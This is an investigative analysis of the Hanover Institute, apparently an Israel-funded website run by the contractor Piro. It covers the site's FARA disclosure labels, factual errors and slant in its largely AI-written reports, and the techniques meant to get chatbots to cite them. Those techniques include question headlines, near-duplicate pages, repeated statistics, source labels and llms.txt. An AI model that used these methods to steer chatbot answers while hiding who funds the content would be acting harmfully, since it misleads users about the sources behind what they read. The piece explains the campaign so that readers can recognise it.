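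Rosenberg told Politico that Israel had hired Piro "to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and to counter misinformation. This defends the site's content but does not answer the critics, because a site can publish accurate facts while giving a false impression of who is behind them. But the critics' evidence about how the institute presented itself does not show that its facts are wrong.

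"Fake think tank" is a fair description in that nobody has found a board, a large staff or decades of signed research at the Hanover Institute. The RAND Corporation, one of the best-known American think tanks, has all three, and it gets most of its income from US government agencies, so government money alone doesn't make a think tank fake. The description is misleading if readers take it to mean that Israel's role was secret or that the institute invented its sources. The notice covers only distribution, so Responsible Statecraft also overstates its contents by saying it discloses that Piro created the organization.

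### The labelling rule

FARA requires an agent that distributes informational materials in the United States to include a "conspicuous statement" that it is doing so on behalf of the foreign client and that more information is on file with the Justice Department. Piro used a standard formula. Prosek Partners (2026), another registered agent, used almost the same words in a January email offering an early look at a report by the FII Institute, a Saudi nonprofit. A reader of that email would have to know already that the FII Institute is Saudi, but Piro's label includes the words "Israel Government Advertising Agency", so it is fairly informative to anyone who finds it.

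The label is hard to find. In the anti-Zionism report, it comes after about 4,000 words (27,000 characters), below the newsletter box and the menus. The Justice Department's long-standing regulation requires printed materials to have the statement at the beginning, while for most other materials the statement only has to accompany them. The department wrote these rules before the web, and it is unclear which one covers a web page. If a page counts as print, Piro put the label in the wrong place. Otherwise, the question is whether small type at the foot of a long page is conspicuous. Piro also distributes IsraelFact, whose notice is much blunter, so a clearer label was evidently possible.

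The department proposed new FARA regulations in January 2025, including changes to the labelling rule. According to Saul Ewing, by the end of that year the department had announced that it was withdrawing planned rules under several other laws, but not yet those under FARA.

Even if Piro's label falls short, a prosecution is unlikely. Wilfully breaking the labelling rule is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. But in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal FARA charges for conduct that resembles traditional espionage, and told the FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. According to Saul Ewing, the department then dropped several charges against Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman, and published several advisory opinions on the FARA website but quickly removed them. The firm also notes that President Trump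 pardoned Cuellar and Michael McMahon, a former New York police officer accused of acting as an agent of China. These events give a contractor little reason to worry about where it puts a label, though none of them concerned small print on a website. A letter asking Piro to move the label is more likely.

Compliance would not end the argument. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, an article on Parscale's campaign, describes Parscale and Israel as more transparent than many foreign agents but reports that critics are still not satisfied.

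### How a chatbot loses the label

A label at the foot of a web page is of little use to someone who reads only a chatbot's answer. Software that prepares pages for search may remove the label, because it often removes menus and footers, where the text is the same on every page and rarely helps to answer a question.

If the label survives, the chatbot still has to select it. If the system cuts the anti-Zionism report into passages of 2,000 characters, the label is in the last of 14, with the newsletter box and the links. A user's question about antisemitism will match the passages that discuss antisemitism, so the model will probably never receive the one with the label. Even if it does, it may leave the label out of a short answer.

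The institute's name is much more likely than the label to reach the user, because it appears in the citation and often in the text as well. A user may read that a figure comes from the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a name that suggests an ordinary research body, without learning that Israel's government paid for the work. To see the label, the user would have to open the link and scroll to the end. Responsible Statecraft reports that chatbots already cite Parscale's websites frequently without flagging them as part of an Israeli influence operation.

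FARA doesn't require a chatbot company to pass the label on, because that duty falls on the foreign client's agent. OpenAI does not become Israel's agent when ChatGPT finds a page by itself. The Justice Department's copies of the reports have the FARA unit's receipt stamp on every page, so a chatbot that retrieved one of them would be more likely to pick up a clue to its origin than one that retrieved the original.

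Piro could fix much of this by stating the funding in the first sentence of each report, where a search system would be more likely to keep it. The institute already includes a similar caution in the text when it cites others. According to Wullman, 55 of the reports attribute casualty and aid figures to "a party to the events", and the institute's own funder is such a party. Chatbot companies could also check the sites they cite against the FARA register. In this case they would have had to use the copies of the reports, because Piro had not yet chosen a website when it registered.

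## What the 124 reports say and how they were written

### Volume and dates

The Hanover Institute published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, from 6 to 14 August, according to a Guardian count relayed by Wullman. It published 73 of them, with almost 354,000 words, on 12 and 13 August, and the Jerusalem Post's separate count for those two days agrees. The other 51 came out at about seven a day.

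The nine-day burst of publishing in August may not account for all 124 reports. At least eleven, including the Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), are dated between 25 June and 7 July, and the copies Piro filed are marked as updated on 6 August. If the early dates are genuine, the institute published at most 113 reports in the nine days, still more than twelve a day.

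The publishing rate also doesn't show how long the writing took. The Hanover Institute's war-crimes report and its *Does Amnesty International Describe Israel's Actions as Genocide and Apartheid?* (2026) both use an Israeli aid figure released in July 2026. The writers can't have finished either report before then, but they could have had several weeks.

The eleven early titles are about antisemitism, conspiracy theories, bias in AI or the language of war coverage. None is about whether Israel has done something wrong, though many of the August titles are. If the dates are genuine, this difference slightly strengthens the case that the Foreign Ministry's July order redirected an existing project.

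The FARA filings are little help in checking the total, because a report can appear in them twice. Piro filed the Hanover Institute's *What Does the Documentary Record Show About Civilian Harm in Gaza?* (2026) on 7 August and again on 11 August, after the institute updated it.

### Did an AI write them?

Responsible Statecraft ran twelve randomly chosen reports through GPTZero, an AI-text detector. GPTZero rated eleven as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. 404 Media tested three reports with another detector, Pangram, which rated all three as entirely AI-written except for the bibliographies. Gizmodo could not independently confirm that AI wrote the reports.

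If the twelve reports were chosen at random and the detector makes no mistakes, a result of twelve out of twelve implies, at 95% confidence, that AI wrote at least 78% of the reports, or about 97 of the 124. This is because, if AI wrote a share *p* of all the reports, the chance that all twelve are AI-written is about *p*¹², which falls below 5% once *p* is below 0.78. The same calculation for three out of three gives a minimum of only 37%, and 404 Media doesn't say whether it picked its three at random.

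Real detectors make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human-written texts, the minimum becomes (0.78 − *f*) / (1 − *f*). With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the minimum stays at about 78%, and with 10% it falls to about 75%. Even a detector that flagged half of all human writing would leave a minimum of 56%.

That calculation assumes that GPTZero's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful because all the reports have the same stiff, formulaic style. If GPTZero mistakes that style for AI writing, it will probably do so in all twelve reports, and twelve tests would provide little more evidence than one. Stanford researchers led by Weixin Liang found a similar problem in 2023, when seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have improved since, but nobody has published a test on human-written think-tank reports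 in the Hanover style.

Pangram's classification of the bibliographies is very weak evidence of whether a person or an AI compiled them, because a reference list consists mostly of names and titles that people wrote.

The Hanover Institute's *Have Israeli Heavy Bombs Wiped Out Entire Families and Neighborhoods?* (2026) includes the tonnage of food entering Gaza and two Norwegian surveys of attitudes to Jews. The same tonnage and surveys appear, with the same date, in the reports on war crimes and Amnesty, as though someone had filled in a template from one set of notes. The Amnesty report also includes a yes-or-no question, whether certain framings correlate with antisemitic attitudes, and the institute answers "Over 55%." The answer was probably not written by a person who understood the question.

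People could in principle have written these 560,000 words. Finishing them in the 26 days from the July work order to 14 August would have taken about 22 people, each writing 1,000 words every day. Nobody has found any trace of a staff that size.

So AI very probably wrote most of the text, but how much people planned, checked or edited it is unknown. In some methods sections, the institute mentions using an AI model, but only to classify data. AI authorship isn't evidence for or against the reports' accuracy. 404 Media calls some of the prose word salad and quotes the line "The reframe is the denominator." That line is close to meaningless, but the passage around it makes a real argument that a conclusion about starvation doesn't become a court ruling just because another organization reaches it too.

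### The framings that recur

Versions of that argument appear throughout the collection. According to Wullman, the Guardian found 20 reports in which the institute answers accusations such as genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has issued a final verdict. The institute attributes casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events" in 55 reports. It cites the same 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments 454 times across 88 reports, 71% of the total.

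That study, by Becker, Ascone and Troschke, covers about 4,500 comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German media outlets. The comments date from May 2021, more than two years before the war that most of the reports are about. The coders classified 26.9% of 1,504 British comments as antisemitic, and the institute repeatedly adds that 5.2% of the antisemitic comments, or about 21, made an analogy with apartheid.

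The figure can't show that people who accuse Israel of apartheid tend to be antisemitic, because it doesn't include how often the other 1,100 British comments made the same comparison. The coders also used a scheme based on the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which counts some statements about Israel as antisemitic in themselves. The Hanover Institute warns in its anti-Zionism report that using the apartheid framing is not by itself antisemitism, but it uses the same percentage in its war-crimes report without that warning.

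The "party to the events" label is fairer, since the institute applies it to both Israeli and Palestinian figures and readers should know who counted the dead. But it affects evidence of harm to Palestinians most, because Palestinian institutions do most of the counting in Gaza. Labeling both sides' figures can also make them look equally doubtful when they are not.

The Hanover Institute writes in the subtitle of *Why Does US Media Undercount the Gaza Death Toll?* (2026) that named organizations challenge the Gaza health ministry's death toll "in both directions". It pairs an estimate in the medical journal The Lancet that the toll was 41% too low with a ceiling of 41,000 civilian deaths from the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, an Israeli research institute. As the Hanover Institute explains in other reports, the center started from the ministry's total of 67,000, then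 subtracted Israel's estimate of 21,000 fighters killed and an allowance for natural deaths, which must be about 5,000. The center's figures therefore imply a total death toll no more than about 7% below the ministry's. Most of the gap between 67,000 and 41,000 is fighters, whom the ministry's total was always meant to include.

The Hanover Institute also tends to limit its statements to "the record" or to sources "carried here", meaning the sources it chose to include. In the heavy-bombs report, it presents a strike that killed 35 members of the Hamdan family as the largest toll "here" that a wire service had reconstructed. That statement is defensible only because the institute left out an Associated Press report from December 2023 that one strike killed 76 members of the al-Mughrabi family.

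In the same report, the institute also states that the Palestinian health ministry is the only body publishing totals for families. This is wrong. In June 2024 the Associated Press published its own investigation identifying 60 families that had each lost at least 25 members.

The institute also answers a different question from the one it asks. It asks whether bombs have wiped out entire neighbourhoods, then answers that no source in its record describes one where "every building and every resident was eliminated", though few people who say a neighbourhood was wiped out mean that everyone in it died.

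### Verdicts and findings

A criminal court decides whether a named person is guilty of a specific charge. The accused has lawyers who can challenge the evidence. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and genocide, the judges must be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The institute is right that an investigative body's finding is not a conviction. The UN Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2021, interviews witnesses and examines footage and documents to work out what happened and who was responsible. It publishes a conclusion when it has reasonable grounds for one, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. Nobody cross-examines the witnesses, and Israel has refused to cooperate with the commission.

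But findings can be well supported without a court verdict, and the lack of one is often a poor guide to what happened. A UN commission reported war crimes in Darfur, Sudan, in January 2005, and the ICC did not convict anyone for crimes there until October 2025, more than twenty years later.

The same problem arises with Gaza. The ICC does not hold trials without the accused, and no state has arrested the Israeli leaders the court wants. There would have been no verdict by August 2026 whether they were guilty or innocent, so the lack of one is hardly evidence either way. The institute explains the rule about absent defendants in its war-crimes report but does not draw this conclusion.

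### The war-crimes report

The Hanover Institute gets most of the legal framework right in this report. The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, does require a higher standard of proof to confirm charges than to issue an arrest warrant, and a higher one still to convict. The court issued warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister, on 21 November 2024, under the lowest standard. The opening answer mentions in its second sentence that three investigative bodies have found war crimes.

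Some of the report is false or incomplete, however:

- The institute states that a case with unexecuted warrants cannot advance to the confirmation of charges. Article 61 of the statute, which the institute cites, allows a confirmation hearing without a suspect who has fled or cannot be found. The ICC held one for the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony in September 2025 and confirmed the charges that November. Whether it could do the same for Netanyahu, whose whereabouts are no secret, is less clear.
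- The institute describes the warrants as covering starvation as a method of warfare and crimes against humanity. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentionally directing attacks against civilians, which is a war crime.
- The institute dates the UN commission's findings against Israel to October 2024 and 2025, and mentions its June 2024 report only for the findings against Hamas. That report also found Israel responsible for war crimes, including starvation, wilful killing, attacks on civilians, forcible transfer and torture.
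- The institute counts an October 2023 statement by Amnesty International as a formal finding of war crimes. By the institute's own description, Amnesty said that specific attacks "must be investigated as war crimes".

Three of the four mistakes make the case against Israel look weaker or less advanced than it was, and the last makes it look stronger. This pattern fits careless, largely automated writing from one-sided notes, and is weak evidence of deliberate lying.

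Correcting all four would not remove the slant, because much of it comes from accurate statements placed where they mislead. In the opening answer, the institute gives an Israeli figure for food deliveries to Gaza of almost 1.8 million metric tons in the roughly eight months up to 7 June 2026. It correctly notes that the figure, from the Israeli defence ministry's aid coordination unit, COGAT, is unaudited. But the period began with the October 2025 ceasefire, and the starvation charge in the ICC warrants covers October 2023 to May 2024. Food delivered after the ceasefire doesn't rebut that charge. Further down, the institute includes three Israeli aid totals from before the ceasefire, but it doesn't mention the famine that the IPC, the UN-backed body that monitors hunger, confirmed in Gaza in August 2025.

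The institute also words its questions differently for the two sides. In the first section, it asks whether any court has convicted Israel of war crimes, and answers no. In the frequently asked questions, it asks whether any "body" has found that Hamas committed war crimes, and answers yes. Both answers are true, but if the institute had swapped the questions, the answers would have been yes for Israel and no for Hamas.

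The report ends on antisemitism. The institute writes that Becker and colleagues found a legal term arriving in comment threads "with older material attached to it". Since the report is about war crimes, the term is presumably "war crimes", but the figures the institute takes from the study measure other things, such as comparisons with apartheid and the Nazis. They don't show how often anyone used the words "war crimes", or whether those who did were antisemitic.

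### The report on Amnesty International

The Hanover Institute answers its headline question directly. Amnesty accused Israel of apartheid in February 2022 and of genocide in December 2024, and the institute quotes Amnesty's conclusion accurately. But in its opening sentence the institute places the two documents "four years apart", while a later section gives the correct interval of two years and ten months. The error favours neither side, but a chatbot is more likely to use the opening sentence than the later figure.

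A more serious mistake concerns an American lawsuit, Defense for Children International-Palestine v. Biden, which a federal court dismissed in January 2024. The institute is right that the judge, Jeffrey White, did not rule on whether Israel was committing genocide, but it wrongly describes the domestic judicial record as "silent on the substance". White wrote in the dismissal order that the evidence indicated that Israel's siege plausibly fell within the ban on genocide, though this comment had no legal force.

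The institute also misstates a study it had described correctly a few pages earlier. Harber and colleagues (2026) found that a model combining antisemitism and conspiracy beliefs about Israel accounted for over 55% of the variation in anti-Israel attitudes. In its conclusion, the institute attributes that 55% to the conspiracy beliefs alone.

The omissions matter more than these errors. The institute presents the legal dispute as one about intent, because international courts require genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from a state's conduct. Some lawyers doubted that Amnesty had met this test, and the institute is right to report that. But in September 2025 the UN Commission of Inquiry concluded that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from Israel's conduct. The institute leaves this out of its report on Amnesty, although its war-crimes report of the same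 date mentions the commission's genocide finding.

It also leaves out two rulings by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states:

- In January 2024, in a case brought by South Africa, the ICJ ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts in Gaza. It had found that Palestinians plausibly had rights under the Genocide Convention that needed protection, but it did not decide whether genocide was taking place.
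- In July 2024 the ICJ issued an advisory opinion that Israel's laws and measures in the occupied territories breach a treaty article banning racial segregation and apartheid. The court did not specify which of the two it meant.

The institute promises to set out what the courts have on record, and these two rulings are the most relevant, though neither finds that Israel committed genocide or apartheid. The institute had not overlooked the court, since it cites two older ICJ judgments, about Bosnia and Croatia, for the strict test of intent.

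The institute also describes Amnesty's evidence so thinly that a reader of the Hanover report could easily conclude Amnesty inferred genocide from fifteen bombings. In a heading, the institute asks how many incidents Amnesty examined, and it answers "Fifteen", meaning fifteen air strikes that killed at least 334 civilians. It adds that Amnesty used interviews and documents, but Amnesty's report is nearly 300 pages long and also covers displacement, the destruction of infrastructure and the obstruction of aid. Amnesty interviewed 212 people and reviewed 102 statements by Israeli officials and others. Those statements were an important part of its argument about intent.

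Amnesty's Israeli section rejected the report's main findings, as the institute says. The institute doesn't mention that the section also said Israel may have committed crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing in Gaza. Including that would have made the section's rejection of the genocide finding more credible, but less useful to Israel.

### Reports that depart from Israel's line

+972 Magazine describes the institute's framing as consistently undermining criticism of Israel. The two reports above fit that description, but the collection is less uniform. The institute answers "Yes" to its own question of whether Israeli strikes have killed entire multigenerational families, and describes the cases in some detail. Responsible Statecraft found that a report on whether the Israeli military is the world's most moral army cites a 2022 poll in which only 47% of Israeli Jews thought so.

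The Hanover Institute's *Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?* (2026) includes data from an internal military database. This is presumably the Israeli intelligence database that +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported on in August 2025, whose figures implied that about five in six of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military disputed those figures, so a contractor working only from official talking points would have had good reason to avoid them.

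One report has as its title the question of whether anti-Zionism is the same as antisemitism. In it, the institute concludes that the research finds "not an equivalence". It also reports that overt antisemitic attitudes are more common on the right than on the left. Gizmodo writes that the institute's reports try to suggest that anti-Zionism and antisemitism are the same, and other reports may do so.

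The clearest break with Netanyahu is *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026), which plays down foreign funding as an explanation for antisemitic incidents at American universities. It compares 20 campuses using federal records of foreign gifts, news reports of arrests at protests in spring 2024, and a database of antisemitic incidents kept by the AMCHA Initiative, an advocacy group. The correlation with the number of incidents was 0.40 for foreign funding and 0.81 for protest arrests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cornell disclosed the most foreign money, $4.2 billion, but had a middling rate of incidents.

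Twenty campuses are too few to support much of this. The institute didn't choose them at random, and even if it had, the true correlation for funding could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The institute is open about the sample and warns that famous universities attract both more protests and more monitoring. It doesn't mention that AMCHA counts some anti-Zionist activity as antisemitic, so the same protest can add to both numbers the institute compares.

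This report rejects one Israeli argument but gives some support to another by shifting attention from foreign donors to the pro-Palestinian protests. The institute says repeatedly that it is not blaming the protests, but a hurried reader, or a chatbot that retrieves only the key findings, will find protests and antisemitism mentioned together alongside a high number.

### The institute's own studies

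The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) describes its methods in more detail than most think tanks would. The institute ran neutral searches such as "gaza explained" on YouTube from the United States, took the 40 most-viewed videos and kept the 36 with English captions. An AI model read each transcript and flagged 72 passages as stating a contested claim as fact in the narrator's own voice. A stricter check removed 22 that were attributed to someone, hedged or not really contested. The institute found the exact words of 44 of the remaining 50 in the transcripts.

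The 50 claims came from 19 of the videos. Thirty favoured the Palestinian narrative, 19 the Israeli one and one neither. This modest lead could be due to chance. If each claim were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, and the probability could be higher because claims from the same video are not independent. The institute stresses that some claims favoured each side.

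The weak point is that the institute counted as contested some claims that evidence can largely settle. Its list of contested questions includes who the land rightfully belongs to, which evidence can't settle. But its examples also include Vox's statement that Zionist forces expelled hundreds of thousands of Palestinians, and a Guardian presenter's statement that Israel had killed more than 64,000 people in Gaza. Israeli historians such as Benny Morris have documented many of the expulsions. On the pro-Israel side, the institute counted a narrator calling Hamas a "terror organization". A video could therefore score badly for stating something true. The institute acknowledges that it measured the direction of claims, not their accuracy.

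The stricter check removed claims that the model had wrongly flagged, but the institute describes no comparable search for claims that the model had missed. If the model detected pro-Palestinian claims more readily than pro-Israeli ones, or the reverse, this check would not have corrected the imbalance. The institute does not report having people classify the videos separately, which would have helped to reveal such an imbalance. A minor inconsistency is that one chart covers 35 transcripts instead of 36.

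For the Rothschild study, the Hanover Institute put its 20 questions to ChatGPT with web search on. According to the methods section, it gave Reddit only five short keyword searches, although the subtitle says Reddit's search got the same questions. The institute had planned ten searches but was limited by "provider availability". The searches returned 164 posts, of which 135 were about the family. An AI model classified 88 as affirming the conspiracy theory, and a second check reduced that to 76, or 56% of the relevant posts. Only 8% corrected the theory.

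The seven-to-one ratio describes the results of five searches, and many of the posts the study quotes came from the forum r/conspiracy. The study apparently counted posts but not the replies beneath them, where Reddit users often correct false claims. The institute also concedes in a chart note that the comparison is uneven, because ChatGPT gives one answer while Reddit returns posts by many people. The finding that ChatGPT rejected the theory every time is sounder, though it covers one chatbot at one point in time.

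In the ChatGPT half of the study, the institute recorded the type of every source that ChatGPT cited. It found fact-checkers, an encyclopedia and official pages such as a central bank's explainer. In its wider set of conspiracy questions, it also found that ChatGPT took part of an answer from a Reddit conspiracy forum. The study is dated 7 July. If that date is genuine, whoever ran it was already collecting data on which pages ChatGPT uses a month before the institute began its run of reports.

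## The techniques used to get the reports cited by chatbots

The Hanover reports are very similar in structure, and the Hanover Institute's *Does Antisemitism Rise After Conflict?* (2026), which Piro filed on 7 August, is representative of most of them.

### One report from top to bottom

The headline is a question, and the line beneath it answers that antisemitic expression rises alongside conflict but not necessarily because of it, and that it rose within minutes of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Topic tags, an introductory paragraph and five key findings follow. The findings contain eighteen figures, not counting dates.

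The body has seven sections, each with a narrower question as its heading, such as what official records show for the first year of the war. The first sentence under each heading answers that question. Seven "frequently asked questions" follow the methods and conclusion, most of which the institute answered earlier with the same numbers.

The institute states five times that antisemitic posts in one network rose 117.57% around the 2020 US election, and four times that anti-Jewish hate crimes in New York rose to 1.97 times the earlier rate. Each repetition gives a retrieval system another chance to select the fact, though it adds little for someone who reads the whole page.

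The three-sentence FAQ entry on New York includes the city, the size of the increase, the periods compared, the margin of error, the study and the fact that it was peer-reviewed. A model that received only this entry could write a sentence from it and attach a citation.

The phrase "before Israel had responded" also appears five times. It comes from the institute's summary of a preprint by Sear and Johnson, who mapped hate and extremism communities on 26 platforms. The phrase suggests that the hostility was not a reaction to anything Israel did, and a chatbot that retrieved any of the five passages would get that suggestion along with the statistic.

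Other parts of the page make sense only for human readers, such as the charts, the newsletter box and the conclusion, which becomes almost a sermon on "the old reflex that local Jews answer for a foreign government".

### Question headlines

Putting questions in headlines is the best-documented technique, since anyone can check it against the filed copies. 404 Media exaggerates slightly in writing that every headline has a question. The filed report on conflict links to another called "How Gaza-War Headlines Name the Agent of Violence", which is not a question.

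A question headline is meant to help both when the search engine ranks pages and when the system scores passages for similarity to the user's question. People in the trade recommend question headlines. *AI Citation Ranking Factors Analysis*, by the search consultancy Zyppy, notes that the titles and subheadings of cited pages often closely match the query. AirOps' *Optimizing for AI Search* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 20.1% of retrieved pages where at least half of the title overlapped with the query, compared with 15% of all retrieved pages.

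The pages' web addresses differ from their headlines. In Novara Media's links, the address of the report "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" reads "starvation policy claim and the standard", and the address of the one on whether Israel's army is the world's most moral reads "the most moral army claim and the code". Publishing software commonly creates the address from a page's first title and keeps it if the title changes, so the writers may have started with a list of claims to rebut and later turned them into questions. If so, they added the question headlines deliberately, though someone carefully optimizing the pages would probably have put the questions in the addresses too.

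### Several versions of one question

Many of the reports address nearly the same question. Novara Media lists "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?" and 404 Media lists "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" Responsible Statecraft found a report on a "deliberate campaign of starvation", in addition to the one on a "policy of starvation". At least three more titles are about the events of 1948 or the loss of Palestinian land. Some of these pairs could be a single report that the institute renamed, but probably not all.

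Near-duplicates are useful because a chatbot often runs several searches for one question, according to Surfer, which sells optimization software. Three differently worded pages on starvation might match more of those searches than a single page would. If two of the pages reach the model, they may also look like two sources that agree. projectosint, a newsletter on investigating with public sources, warns that many websites repeating one claim do not independently confirm it, and the same is true of many pages on one website.

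The tactic can also fail, because search engines often group near-identical pages and show only one, and a hundred thin pages on a new site can look like spam. Rock The Rankings' *Presence in AI answers* lists "publish more" among the fixes that don't work, arguing that models cite claims that other sources support. The firm sells an alternative, so it has an interest in saying this.

The report titles clearly overlap, but the reason is uncertain. Nobody has published a list of queries the institute was trying to match, and a client who wanted an answer to every common accusation against Israel would also have ended up with overlapping reports.

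### Direct answers, statistics and sources

Putting the answer first affects which passage the system selects. Citing statistics and named sources is supposed to help at the next step, when the model uses only some of the selected passages.

The reports closely match the standard advice for getting cited by chatbots. RebelMouse, a publishing-software company, tells readers to open each section with a complete, self-contained answer. Citing a Princeton-led study from 2024, it lists three especially effective additions: credible sources cited in the text, specific statistics, and quotations from named authorities. The report on conflict has the first two throughout but quotes no experts.

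Responsible Statecraft mentions footnotes and tables of contents, but the copy of the conflict report that Piro filed cites sources by author and year in brackets, usually followed by a label such as "peer-reviewed", "preprint" or "monitoring organization". "Peer-reviewed" appears about thirty times. Academic authors don't label their citations like this, because readers can look at the reference list. A model that receives one passage from the middle of the page may not have the list, but the label still marks the source as respectable. The labels might also be left over from instructions to the AI that probably drafted the text.

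The institute was less careful about including working links, although the source list in the filed copy prints web addresses and DOIs (permanent identifiers for academic papers). Links would have been easy to add and would have helped readers and any software that checks sources.

### Neutral tone

Responsible Statecraft argues that the neutral tone helps the reports appeal to chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. This is plausible because AI companies train their chatbots to be even-handed on political disputes, so a model can reuse a sentence about "the standard of proof" unchanged but would have to rewrite or attribute an angry one. Like the statistics, the tone would affect how a model uses a passage it has already retrieved.

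The tone, though, is the weakest evidence among the techniques that the reports were written for chatbots. Think tanks wrote this way long before chatbots existed, and a government trying to persuade sceptical Americans would choose the same tone anyway. Responsible Statecraft reports no test of whether it made a difference.

### llms.txt

404 Media found an llms.txt file on the site. This is a plain text file, placed at a standard address, that gives AI systems a short summary of a website and a list of links with one-line descriptions. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of Answer.AI, proposed the format in September 2024. He argued that web pages are full of menus, advertising and code, which waste the limited amount of text a model can read at once. The much older robots.txt file instead lists pages that crawlers should stay away from.

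An llms.txt file would help at the start of retrieval, when a system is finding and reading pages, but only if the system reads the file. Google's John Mueller, who advises website owners, wrote in 2025 that no AI system was using llms.txt, and compared it to the "keywords" tag, which search engines stopped using because site owners abused it. Google also told site owners that year that they needed no special AI text files to appear in its AI answers. OpenAI and Anthropic published llms.txt files for their own developer manuals, which programmers feed to coding assistants. But in their instructions to other websites, the companies discussed robots.txt and didn't promise that their search crawlers would read llms.txt. These statements are about a year older than the Hanover site, and companies can change their crawlers without announcing it.

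The llms.txt file probably did little to get the reports cited, and it may not show what the builders wanted either. Unlike everything else on the site, it has no use for human readers or ordinary search rankings, but many site owners may have one without knowing it. The Niskanen Center, an established Washington think tank, has one that was generated by a search-optimization plugin called All in One SEO, according to its first line. 404 Media doesn't report whether somebody wrote Hanover's by hand.

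### What Piro sells

Selling visibility in AI answers is common. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Profound, one of the larger firms in the business, had raised $96 million and had more than 700 corporate customers, including Target and Walmart.

Piro, which describes itself as a "brand entertainment studio with Hollywood DNA", entered this market from film and advertising. Rosenberg produced Spike Lee's film "Inside Man". In a July LinkedIn post, Rosenberg wrote that Piro had spent months "reverse-engineering" how a chatbot writes its paragraph about a company. According to the post, the resulting process, which Rosenberg called AI Story Optimization, finds where a brand's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" and strengthens the signals that AI systems pick up.

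The sales page, Piro's *Does AI tell the right story about your brand?*, was online by June. It divides the service into five parts:

- **Listen:** Piro maps what models read about a client's field, including Reddit, YouTube, review sites and publishers.
- **Measure:** It tracks how often chatbots mention and cite the client compared with named competitors.
- **Create:** It writes content "engineered to be lifted into an answer".
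- **Defend:** It looks for damaging material that a model might use and tries to resolve it.
- **Orchestrate:** It repeats the process on a schedule, and promises to have a reply to a competitor published and cited within a week.

Piro's page is advertising. It is good evidence of what the company offers, but it doesn't name the brand behind its main success story or show the data, so it gives little reason to believe the service works. It also doesn't mention governments.

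Still, much of it resembles the Hanover project. The institute studied YouTube's most-watched explainers, Reddit posts about the Rothschilds and the sources ChatGPT cited on the same subject. Piro says it monitors these platforms. The studies could be market research that Piro would have done for any client, written up as scholarship.

Piro also tells customers that AI recommendations depend mostly on content the customers don't own. For a shoe company, that means reviews and forums. For Israel, it would mean newspapers, human rights groups and research institutes, because there are obvious reasons to discount a page from the Foreign Ministry. A site with the name and look of an independent institute avoids that problem, because the content the client paid for looks like someone else's in a chatbot's list of sources.

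Piro promises a first citation within a week. Politico found ChatGPT citing the institute little more than a week after the launch. That is close to the advertised speed, but it doesn't show that Piro's method caused the citation. If Piro did the "Measure" part for LaPam, it will have a record of chatbot answers from before and after the launch, but no such record is public.

### Res and Hai Tran

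Piro apparently brought in a specialist to build the site. *Israel launches campaign to influence AI responses on Gaza* (2026), the Saudi outlet Ajel News's summary of Politico's story, says that the site was created or hosted by Res, a Seattle AI start-up with clients such as Nike and Intel. +972 Magazine says Res's service analyses how chatbots find sources, then shows companies how to write content that chatbots will treat as credible and cite.

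Ajel News also identifies Hai Tran as the founder and chief executive of Res. A Hai Tran registered as Piro's subcontractor in July. Press accounts of that registration gave no reason to connect Tran with Res, but Tran has now connected the two by stating that a short-form registration with the Justice Department discloses the company's role. Short forms are for individuals, so a search of the register for "Res" may still find nothing.

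Tran's statement also suggests that half of the July work order's budget was for the head of a company that specializes in getting content cited by chatbots, since the $50,000 fee probably came out of that order.

Res's role is less certain. Ajel News reports that the company created or hosted the site, while CTech, drawing on the same Politico story, credits it with building and operating the site. +972 Magazine writes that the site was "built using" Res, which could mean that Piro's staff built it with Res's software. None of the three reports that Res wrote the text.

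There is some evidence that Res hosted the institute's website. A copy of the institute's homepage was on Res's website but disappeared after Politico contacted the company. The reports' addresses also place them in a folder called "hanover", which is unnecessary on a site with only one institute but normal on a system that holds sites for several clients. The copy on Res's website may have been a draft for Piro to check. Its removal looks bad, but a company might delete a forgotten draft just because a reporter had pointed it out.

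### Did someone build the site for chatbots?

Nobody involved has said that the format was designed for AI systems. Politis reports Politico's judgement that it seems to be, along with the caveat that Piro's filings do not state such an aim. CTech writes that, "according to the documents", the articles were meant to supply material for AI systems. CTech probably misread Politico, since neither the U.S. Department of Justice's copy of the April order nor other accounts of the July order mention AI.

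The omission is some evidence that LaPam did not ask Piro to influence chatbots. Parscale's contract did state that aim, and Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the work involved using websites to influence ChatGPT and Claude. If LaPam had wanted the same from Piro, it had no obvious reason to leave it out of the order. But the July order, as reported, is short and general, and leaves most choices of method to the contractor.

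Most features of the reports don't show whether they were written for chatbots, because the same features also suit ordinary search. For years before ChatGPT, Google displayed short answers taken from web pages above its normal results, and site owners learned to write a question, answer it in one sentence and add an FAQ. Alice Lee of NewsGuard told Responsible Statecraft that the institute's site seemed designed to reach Americans through either search engines or AI chatbots.

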